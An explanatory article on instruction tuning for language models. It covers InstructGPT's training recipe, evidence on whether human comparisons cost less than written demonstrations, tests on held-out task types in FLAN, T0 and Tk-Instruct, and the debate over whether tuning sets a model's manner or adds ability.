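# Instruction tuning, unseen instructions, and the cost of human comparisons against demonstrations

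## What instruction tuning is, and the claim that judging costs less than writing

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model estimates which token (a word or a piece of a word) comes next in a text, and it writes whole passages by repeating this step. Developers first train it on trillions of tokens from the web, books and code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on many different instructions, each paired with a good answer. Afterwards the model follows those instructions and many others that were not in its training data.

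Writing good answers takes time and skill, so developers also collect a second kind of data. They show a person two answers from a model, ask which is better, and train on the choice. Researchers often justify this as cheaper because judging an answer is easier than writing one. That is plausible, but only measurements of human labour can settle it.

### One instruction, two models

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave two OpenAI models the same request, written in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model, produced three more story requests, about a child curious about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that the team had tuned, wrote the story, in which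 the frog, lost and exhausted, jumps into a time machine and lands in the past on a starry night.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is different from performing the task a user wants. Writing exercises on the web often appear in lists, so GPT-3 is likely to continue one exercise with more. Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) shows the same contrast with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name and continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a tuned model of the same size, names the president, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

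Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to show the contrast, but did not select among the outputs. The contrast is also less absolute than the frog example suggests. When asked about some code, GPT-3 answered about half the time and otherwise did something else, such as listing multiple-choice options.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the training they feed

A demonstration is an answer that someone writes to show the model what a good response to an instruction looks like. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce such answers token by token. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the instruction and the preceding part of the answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the token in the demonstration more probable. The base model was trained on the same prediction task with different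 text. Developers usually don't train the model to predict the tokens of the instruction, so it learns to write answers rather than instructions, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different instructions.

A comparison is a judgement that one answer to an instruction is better than another. In an example from Lambert's slides, the instruction is to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old. One answer covers the Apollo program and the collection of samples. The other describes a special rocket and two astronauts who walked around and came home safely. Most adults would pick the second answer, and they wouldn't have to write an explanation for a child themselves. But a comparison is only relative, so both answers may still be bad.

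Preference training is any training on comparisons. In the older method, a separate reward model learns from the comparisons to give higher scores to the kind of answer people chose. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

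### The InstructGPT recipe

InstructGPT combined these pieces in an order that became standard in the field. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labellers, through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The labellers wrote some of the instructions, or prompts, and the rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

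| Step | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

In the first step, labellers wrote demonstrations and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers also had to write most of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. Some prompts were templates with several worked examples, and the team recombined the examples to make several training items from each template, so the 12,725 prompts contain fewer than 12,725 distinct instructions.

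For the second step, the fine-tuned model produced several answers to each prompt and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. The team chose rankings over single pairs to speed up collection. Ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives thirty-six, so the reward model trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as there were prompts. To save money, the team had only one labeller do most of the rankings.

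The third step needed no labels. The model wrote an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and the reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores. The algorithm also penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of the fine-tuned model from step one, called the reference model. Without such a penalty, a model can drift towards answers that score well but read badly. The team also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because the model otherwise got worse at some standard language tests. Developers can repeat the second and third steps by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of answers from the supervised models.

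Labellers preferred the finished InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Labellers even preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Supervised fine-tuning produced a clear improvement over GPT-3, and training on comparisons produced another.

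### What has changed by 2026

Developers still use the three steps, but they have added others and changed where the data comes from. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data in finished models, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical components. Instruction datasets have grown from roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT to roughly a million for Tülu 3 in 2024, according to Lambert, and language models now write most of the answers in them. Much of the reinforcement learning has moved to tasks where a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, which need neither a reward model nor comparisons.

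*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents one such pipeline at Amazon in full. It has eight stages and starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by other models. Six stages of reinforcement learning follow, on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use. RLHF comes last because a model can exploit a learned score more easily than a test that checks the answer. The team commissioned no new human annotation. For RLHF, it took 75,815 prompts from a public collection of comparisons, ignored the accompanying human choices, and scored the answers with an existing, freely available reward model.

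Some developers still collect preference data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes using newly collected data to help train a specialist model for conversation. The larger Nemotron model then learned from that specialist and several others. People also still write demonstrations where models are weak. Lambert gives healthcare and law as examples. A good answer in those fields takes an expert, so the price of a demonstration matters most there.

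### The claim and its support

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote that relative human judgements of answer quality are "often easier to collect than expert demonstrations". They gave this as the reason later work had moved from instruction tuning to preferences. The passage contains no measurement and no citation for the claim itself. Their experiments did not compare the two ways of collecting data either. They generated the preference pairs for one task with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and used comparisons gathered by earlier teams for the other two.

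The wording is also ambiguous, because "easier" could mean faster, cheaper, less tiring, or possible for people with less training. The sentence compares judgements by people of unstated skill with demonstrations by experts, so both the task and the person change. If only a doctor can write a correct answer to a medical question, it may also take a doctor to see which of two fluent answers is correct. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise to make.

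The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) makes the claim more strongly. It says that asking users for ideal answers at scale is "prohibitively expensive and cognitively demanding", and that people are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. The passage cites earlier research to show that preference data is practical, but gives no price for either task. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead lists the cost and operational complexity of collecting preference data among the main challenges. Another challenge it lists is that the answers being compared should come from the model being trained. Comparisons may therefore lose value when the model changes, and a price per comparison doesn't include that expense.

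InstructGPT's data give some reason to doubt that judging is less work than writing. The median demonstration was 18 tokens long, about a sentence, for prompts that labellers had written, and 39 tokens for customers' prompts. To rank answers, a labeller read between four and nine of them, rated each for quality on a scale of 1 to 7, answered a series of yes-or-no questions about each, and put them in order. Some of these rankings quite possibly took longer than some of the demonstrations. However, a demonstration's length is a poor guide to the effort of writing it, and a developer who wants only a choice between two answers can drop the ratings and the questions.

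### Three claims in one

Under the phrase "easier to collect" lie three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that a comparison costs less per item than a demonstration. We can test this by timing people at both tasks or comparing what they earn for each, provided the instructions are the same and the people are equally skilled. The answer depends on what counts as an item. A labeller who ranks nine answers does one piece of work but produces thirty-six pairs, which overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new choices worse.

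For a developer with a fixed budget, a more useful claim would be that comparisons improve a model more per hour of labour or per dollar. A low price per item does not establish this. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, while a demonstration of forty tokens gives the model forty predictions to learn from. But comparisons concern answers the model actually produces, so training on them can penalise the model's own mistakes, which demonstrations never show. InstructGPT's results do not show which kind of data improves a model more for the same money or labour. The model with preference training used all the supervised model's demonstrations plus 33,207 ranked prompts, so it had more human work as well as a different kind. Its training also took more computing, about 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model against 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning. (A petaflop/s-day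 is a day of calculation at a million billion operations a second.) A fair test would spend the same sum on each method and compare the resulting models.

A further claim is that preference training carries over better to new instructions. The cost of labels does not imply this, and Rafailov and colleagues credit instruction tuning itself with generalising beyond the instructions in its training set. One argument for the claim is that a reward model can extend human judgement to more prompts by scoring answers that no person has labelled, as it did for the 31,144 prompts in InstructGPT's last step. That works only as far as the scores stay accurate. Chang and colleagues had to leave instruction-following prompts out of their RLHF stage because their reward model could not reliably determine whether an answer met complex constraints.

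The French frog story is a real case of a model following an instruction unlike most of its training, since about 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English. But it does not settle the question either, because Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and the model had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons. To separate the effects of the two, researchers have to keep whole tasks out of training and use these held-out tasks to test models that differ only in the kind of human data they received.

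## Training on written demonstrations, and tests on tasks left out of training

Supervised fine-tuning makes the tokens of a demonstration more probable. The training algorithm needs a single number to measure how improbable they still are, and this number is the loss. For an instruction x and a demonstration made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

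Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token of the demonstration, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would write the whole demonstration. Minimising it is an example of maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the rule with a coin that lands heads 17 times out of 20. The maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 0.85, the value that makes that outcome most probable.

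In the example below, the instruction is "Which planet is the largest?", the demonstration is "It is Jupiter", and the probabilities are invented. The last row is a stop marker, which ends the model's output.

| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Jupiter | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
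| (end of answer) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Whole answer | 0.004 | 5.52 | 0.35 | 1.06 |

Most of the initial loss comes from the first and last tokens. A base model might well continue the question with more quiz questions, so it gives "It" a low probability. It also gives a low probability to stopping after three words. It has already partly learned the fact, so training changes the form of the answer more than its content in this example. Because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one, making "It" more probable also makes other openings less probable, including a plain "Jupiter" that would have served the user just as well.

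A lower loss does not always mean a better model. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their demonstrations, the loss on demonstrations kept out of training began to rise after one pass through the data. But labellers' ratings of the answers improved with further passes, and the team trained for sixteen passes in total.

### Turning existing datasets into instructions

The first large studies of instruction tuning reused datasets that researchers had built for single language tasks, such as translation or classifying reviews, instead of commissioning new demonstrations. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, converted 62 datasets to train a Google model called FLAN. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same for an openly released model called T0.

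The conversion uses templates. A dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, stores each example as a premise, a hypothesis and a numerical label. One T0 template turns every example in the dataset into the question "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and the labels 0, 1 and 2 into "yes", "maybe" and "no". If the premise is "Nina sold her bicycle in May", the hypothesis is "Nina owned a bicycle" and the label is 0, the program fills in the question and attaches "yes" as the demonstration.

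Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of them reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the instruction, because a model may otherwise spread its probability over many ways of saying yes. The T0 team collected templates through an open call and encouraged contributors to vary the style. Thirty-six people helped to build a pool of 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. In one template, the user is an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether two posts ask the same thing and can be merged.

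Demonstrations made this way were very cheap for the teams that used them, since a few hundred templates turned existing datasets into hundreds of thousands of training examples. Earlier projects had already paid people to label the data. The method also limits the kinds of answers a model is trained on. Many are a single word or a short phrase, because the original datasets needed answers that a program could score.

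### Leaving out a whole type of task

A model tested on its training examples may simply have memorised them, so researchers normally keep some examples back. For instruction tuning this is too weak a test, because the aim is a model that can do tasks it has never practised. Wei and colleagues used a stricter design:

1. Sort the datasets into types according to what they ask for. The 62 datasets fell into twelve types, including translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference.
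2. Remove every dataset of one type.
3. Fine-tune the base model on the remaining datasets.
4. Give the model instructions for the removed type and score its answers.
5. Start again from the base model with a different type removed.

Testing a model on an unseen type of task requires removing every dataset of that type from training. Several public datasets test natural language inference with different sentences, so a model trained on all but one of them would already have practised the task thousands of times. A good score on the last would show only that it can handle new sentences. Task types can also overlap. Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is similar to deciding whether one follows from the other, so Wei and colleagues also removed the paraphrase datasets whenever they tested inference.

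Webson and colleagues instead trained one main model and left four types of task out of its training entirely: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a passage, and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. They also reported the median score over all the available prompts, because a researcher who tries several prompts on the test task and reports the best has used the test data to choose the prompt.

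"Held-out" tasks are left out of instruction tuning, but these tests do not control the base model's earlier training text, which may include examples of the same tasks. Webson and colleagues point out that many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, which are demonstrations of question answering. Wei and colleagues searched their base model's training text for passages from the test sets and found many. Scores were not systematically lower on examples without overlap, and most of the overlapping text was background passages rather than questions with answers.

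### What the models could do

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) extended the approach from dozens of datasets to 1,616 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which they collected from 88 contributors. Each task had a written definition, averaging 57 words, and usually some worked examples. They kept twelve categories of tasks for testing and excluded any training task built from the same source dataset as a test task. They called the trained model Tk-Instruct.

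| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion | 11 billion |
| Training data | Up to 62 datasets, less the removed types | 39 datasets | 757 English tasks |
| Kept out | One type at a time | Four types | Twelve categories |
| Form of instruction | Ten short templates per dataset | About eight templates per dataset | One long definition and two worked examples |
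| Result on held-out tasks | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets | Matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets | Scored 62.0, against 45.0 for GPT-3 |

GPT-3 is about sixteen times the size of T0 and Tk-Instruct. Comparing each model with its own base model is more informative than comparing it with GPT-3, because only the instruction tuning differs. FLAN answered 77.4% of the questions in a school science dataset correctly, against 41.8% for its base model. Its score for English-to-French translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 11.2 to 32.9. These scores are averages over the templates. The count of 20 datasets out of 25 uses the template that worked best on a separate development set, which makes FLAN look somewhat better.

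Instruction tuning did not improve performance on some tasks. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that involve common sense or pronouns and are written as unfinished text. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, its average score fell from 57.0% before tuning to 56.4% after. Wei and colleagues think that instructions add almost nothing to tasks that already look like next-word prediction. A result from T0 supports this. Its median score on HellaSwag was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% when Webson and colleagues removed them.

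Tk-Instruct was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in words and word order. Its base model scored 30.2, barely above the 28.5 from copying the answer in one of the worked examples. A model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3, so instruction tuning on other tasks closed more than two thirds of the gap between the base model and direct training. Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's answers at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. However, the prompts included two worked examples of each new task, so the model did not have to rely on the task definition alone.

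Chung and colleagues (2022) at Google raised the number of tasks to 1,836 and tuned versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models. The average improvement was 9.4%. They also added demonstrations that spell out the reasoning before the answer, so that average doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more tasks.

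### Tasks, examples, size and wording

A developer paying for demonstrations needs to know which of these factors produced the improvement. The studies varied them separately, at least in part.

Training on more kinds of task helped in all of these studies. Wei and colleagues held out three types of task for testing and added the other seven to the training data one at a time. Average performance rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. T0's median scores improved on all five test datasets when the number of training datasets rose from 39 to 49, and again when it rose to 55. Wang and colleagues found a log-linear relation up to 757 tasks, so each doubling of the number of tasks added roughly the same number of points. More tasks could also make up for a smaller model, as one trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as the 48.4 scored by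 a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks.

More examples of the same task helped much less. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct, performance on held-out tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task, although the tasks had about 3,100 each on average. At 64 per task, all 757 tasks need fewer than 50,000 examples. This suggests that a budget for demonstrations is better spent on new kinds of instruction than on more answers to familiar ones. However, these were narrow tasks, where one instruction applies to every example. A request such as "write a short story" is much broader, and the experiment did not measure how many demonstrations it needs. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes a continuing disagreement about the total number of examples, with some researchers favouring large mixtures and others small, carefully chosen sets.

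The evidence conflicts on whether instruction tuning helps small models with held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and tested them on such tasks. Those with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved substantially, but those with 8 billion or fewer did worse than before tuning. Learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for following instructions in general. Yet Webson and colleagues found that tuning improved a model with only 3 billion parameters on held-out tasks. They suggest two explanations for the difference but did not test either. Their base model, T5, had first learned to fill in missing passages, which often prepares a model better than next-word prediction alone, and their templates were more varied.

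Later results are evidence against a general threshold at 8 billion parameters. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) tuned LLaMA-2-7B, which like FLAN was trained to predict the next word, and its scores on unseen tasks more than doubled. The harm that Wei and colleagues measured probably came from their particular small base models or their training data, not from small size itself. Larger models still generalise better when other things are equal. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, performance rose log-linearly with size from the smallest T5 model to the largest.

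Practice on many tasks cannot account for all of FLAN's improvement, because the instructions also matter. Wei and colleagues trained one version of FLAN on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only the dataset's name in front of each input. On four types of task left out of training, the first averaged 37.3 and the second 47.0 at best, against 55.2 for normal FLAN.

It is less clear whether phrasing the same instruction in many ways helps. FLAN did about as well with one template per dataset as with ten. For T0, going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median on eight of eleven held-out datasets and reduced sensitivity to the exact phrasing on seven. The T0 team again credits the greater variety of its templates.

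Large changes in the form of an instruction lower performance more than changes in wording. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a model trained only on task definitions scored 45.0 when given a definition, but 36.4 when given two worked examples instead. A model trained only on pairs of worked examples dropped from 49.3 to 22.4 when given a definition. Training on both removed most of this weakness. T0 had done well on its own held-out tasks, but on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with its long definitions and examples, it scored 32.3, only two points above the untuned T5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of instruction caused the low score.

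### Task diversity in recent work

These experiments are several years old, and their models are small or weak by current standards, but the main finding has held up in newer settings. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that adding instruction data does not reliably improve a model. The range of subjects and tasks in a dataset and the amount of information in its examples together predicted the loss on unseen examples well.

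*DIVE* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. Increasing the number of training examples from 12,000 to 48,000 without adding new kinds of task or tool did not close the gap on unfamiliar tests, and it widened the gap on most of them.

The advantage of variety can also be small. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten kinds of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar benchmarks, and one trained on three kinds scored 53.0. The second model had 3.3 times as much data for each kind, so the totals were about equal. The difference is only 0.6 points, though the paper calls the finding striking. The training was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so the result may not apply to training on demonstrations.

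Newer evidence on wording favours the T0 result. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on puzzles such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Models trained on an unchanging prompt learned to treat it as a constant and failed when the instructions changed. Training with varied prompts largely fixed this. The puzzles are a narrow case, but they show how a model can score well on a task without using the instruction.

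Most of this research varies the instructions. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, also varied the answers by choosing training sets whose responses used a wider range of tokens. The tuned models' performance correlated more strongly with diversity in the answers than with diversity in the instructions, and the most diverse set of answers gave the best results of the six strategies they compared. A long list of different instructions may therefore be less useful to anyone commissioning demonstrations if the answers all use similar wording.

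### How new a held-out task is

Wang was first author on *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and Wang's 2025 dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, describes that project's result as generalisation at the level of tasks. This depends on the tasks being distinct, and the boundaries between them are partly a matter of judgement. Webson and colleagues call their own grouping an imperfect heuristic. For instance, some researchers treat common sense as one task, although its datasets range from household instructions to graduate-level theorems.

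He and colleagues go further and argue against judging generalisation by the categories people sort tasks into. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 1,600 tasks and tested it on others throughout training, changing only the order of the training examples between runs. When the order was random, the loss on the test tasks fell gradually. When the examples were grouped by task, the loss on some test tasks dropped suddenly as the model reached training examples that closely resembled the test examples, even though they belonged to a different task. Putting the most similar examples first made the loss fall sooner. He and colleagues conclude that the model's generalisation is "not truly" zero-shot, the usual term for doing a task without having seen examples of it.

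A model that does well on a type of task left out of training may be drawing on similar tasks in the types that remained, so the held-out results don't by themselves show that it can follow entirely unfamiliar instructions. The results are still useful, because users' requests also resemble one another and a developer can try to train on tasks similar to them. But a held-out score depends on how similar the held-out tasks are to the training data, which can't be judged from the name of a task type.

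In one of He and colleagues' experiments, scores on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 after only 160 training examples. The model is very unlikely to have learned many new skills from so few.

Held-out tests are also limited because they mostly reward doing a task in the usual way. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set of reading exercises, the smallest model still chose the correct option for 96% of the questions it had answered correctly under normal instructions, compared with 4% for the largest. An ordinary test would have counted the smallest model's correct answers as successes, although they violated the instruction.

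### Requests from real users

All the tests so far use tasks that researchers selected. Ouyang and colleagues instead used requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's website, taken only from customers whose data had not been used for training. They fine-tuned the full-size GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the T0 data, with about a million examples each. Labellers then compared these models' answers with those of InstructGPT.

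Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time (±4 points for each). The FLAN and T0 versions were better than plain GPT-3, but about as good as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model trained mostly on short answers is poorly prepared to write a story. The second is that public datasets contain too little of the variety found in real users' requests.

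Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, make the same criticism of the older collections and try to fix the problem. They turned about 18 million queries, most of them from real users, into templates and matched the templates to web documents. A model then filled in each template and took the answer mainly from the document's words. Models trained from scratch on these pairs beat models trained on the same amount of ordinary text in three tests of answer quality. Because the method also replaces the base model's training, the experiment does not show whether more realistic templates would have fixed FLAN's shortcomings.

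The 78% figure reflects differences between the full training methods, including the comparisons that only InstructGPT learned from. The supervised model from the first step of InstructGPT's training is a better baseline for judging what the demonstrations contributed. The FLAN version won 29.8% of the time against this baseline, and the T0 version won 26.8%, though both were trained on nearly eighty times as many examples as the baseline, whose training set had fewer than 13,000 prompts. A large part of InstructGPT's advantage over them was therefore in place before any training on comparisons.

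InstructGPT and its baseline had an advantage because their training prompts came partly from the same website as the test requests, and some of the people who judged the answers had also supplied training data. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Tk-Instruct had the advantage, and it beat InstructGPT by 62.0 to 52.1 with a sixteenth of the parameters. T0, which had also learned from public datasets but with a different style of instruction, scored far below both. Across the two tests, the similarity of the demonstrations to the requests predicted success better than the number of demonstrations did.

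## What instruction tuning teaches, and which new instructions still fail

Researchers give two explanations for why tuned models follow instructions that were not in their training data. One is that the base model can already do the tasks, and tuning mostly teaches it the format and manner of a helpful answer. The other is that tuning also makes the model better at the tasks themselves. A thousand good demonstrations may be enough if tuning only teaches format and manner, but more are worth paying for if it also adds ability.

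### Evidence that tuning mostly sets the manner

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities before tuning, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 of these from the question site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, took 50 from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

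Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold, but ChatGPT's ratings of the answers did not improve. Better answers in the training data did raise the ratings, and more varied prompts probably did too.

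Of the 50 LIMA test prompts that the team examined closely, 43 had a training example with a related format. The team then assembled 20 prompts without one, and LIMA failed on four of them, compared with six of the original 50. These samples are too small to show whether the difference is real. Conversation was a clearer weakness. LIMA had trained only on single requests, and 15 of its 42 replies in live conversations failed. After the team added 30 dialogues to the training data, only one reply in 46 failed. The team attributes this improvement to an ability that the base model already had, but LIMA still needed training on conversations to converse reliably.

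A thousand demonstrations can still take a lot of work to produce. The team's written answers averaged 334 tokens, far longer than most InstructGPT demonstrations. The team says that the mental effort of creating such examples is significant and difficult to scale up.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers with an empty string in place of each instruction, so the training never showed which request an answer was for. They then gave the model ordinary instructions, and a language model acting as judge preferred its answers to those of a normally tuned model 43.3% of the time. Equal quality would give 50%, and the untuned base model won only 2.4%.

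They suggest the method works because the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. They checked how often a model gives an instruction's own answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. So after a request for a tiramisu recipe, the base model usually ranks a tiramisu recipe above other answers. But it probably ranks text that isn't an answer, such as a request for a cake recipe, even higher. Training on answers raises the probability of answers in general, and the existing ranking then favours the right one.

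Much cruder changes had some effect too. A version of Llama-2-7B trained only to write poems from their titles won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, and models trained on such narrow tasks still wrote biographies and recipes on request. Training on records of chess games did not help, and the resulting model won 2.1%. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three rules by hand, which gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules and no fine-tuning, the base model won 24.4%.

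Llama-2's original training text may have included instruction data, which would make these results less surprising. But the answer-only method worked equally well (43.7%) on OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any. A more serious limitation is that the judge compared the overall quality of answers, which can be high even when the content is wrong.

### Evidence that tuning also adds ability

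Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested tuned models on benchmarks with objective scoring. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, questions that take several steps, and instruction following. Performance rose as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples, and b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. The curve can't continue past 100%, but it still fitted the results from the largest mathematics dataset, which had 7,500 examples. Progress was less regular for instruction following than for mathematics and coding.

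Their most telling experiment compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one tuned on about 1,000 examples from the LIMA data and the other on about 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new mathematics problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's own evaluation prompt, it preferred the LIMA version in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics version in 0.24%. GPT-4o evidently favored the conversational style of the LIMA version's answers, even though most of them were wrong. Win rates like those in the LIMA and Hewitt experiments can therefore miss a large difference in ability.

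The team also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full dataset. This fits LIMA's claim about format, but not the broader claim that tuning adds no new abilities.

### What would tell the explanations apart

A model can become more accurate without learning anything new. The mathematics examples may have taught Llama to reason better, or only to apply reasoning it could already do, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. To find out, researchers can show the base model the right format in another way, such as with worked examples in the prompt. They can also sample many answers from it and check whether any are correct. If the base model then does as well as the tuned one, tuning mostly drew out an ability the model already had. If a large gap remains, tuning probably added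 something.

In one experiment that comes close to this, the team collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ends and wrote a direct question and a multi-step question about each. For example, one direct question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the multi-step version was who that artist's father is. The prompt contained the news item, so the model only had to use it.

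| Version of Llama-3-8B | Direct questions correct | Multi-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49% | 34% |
| Tuned on LIMA | 58% | 48% |
| Tuned on other multi-step questions | 86% | 71% |

LIMA's general training in how to answer raised the multi-step score by 14 points. Practice on other multi-step questions, none of which mentioned these events, raised it by another 23. The general training therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement. The test is small. Its questions also had the same structure as the practice questions, so the gain from practice shows better use of new facts rather than skill at an unfamiliar kind of problem.

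Both explanations are probably right about different things. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier work that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic tokens, but finds that reasoning may be less superficial. A model can learn a helpful manner from a small, varied set of demonstrations, but to do mathematics reliably it needs many more examples, and they have to be about mathematics.

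### Whether models use the instruction

A model can also do well on a new task without making much use of the instruction. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained and tested 770-million-parameter versions of Tk-Instruct with reduced task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of permitted labels, and for tasks that require free text they removed the definition entirely. These models scored almost as well on new tasks as models with the full definitions.

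They then restored the definitions and trained on worked examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training items per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference. With 200, correct examples gave a slight advantage.

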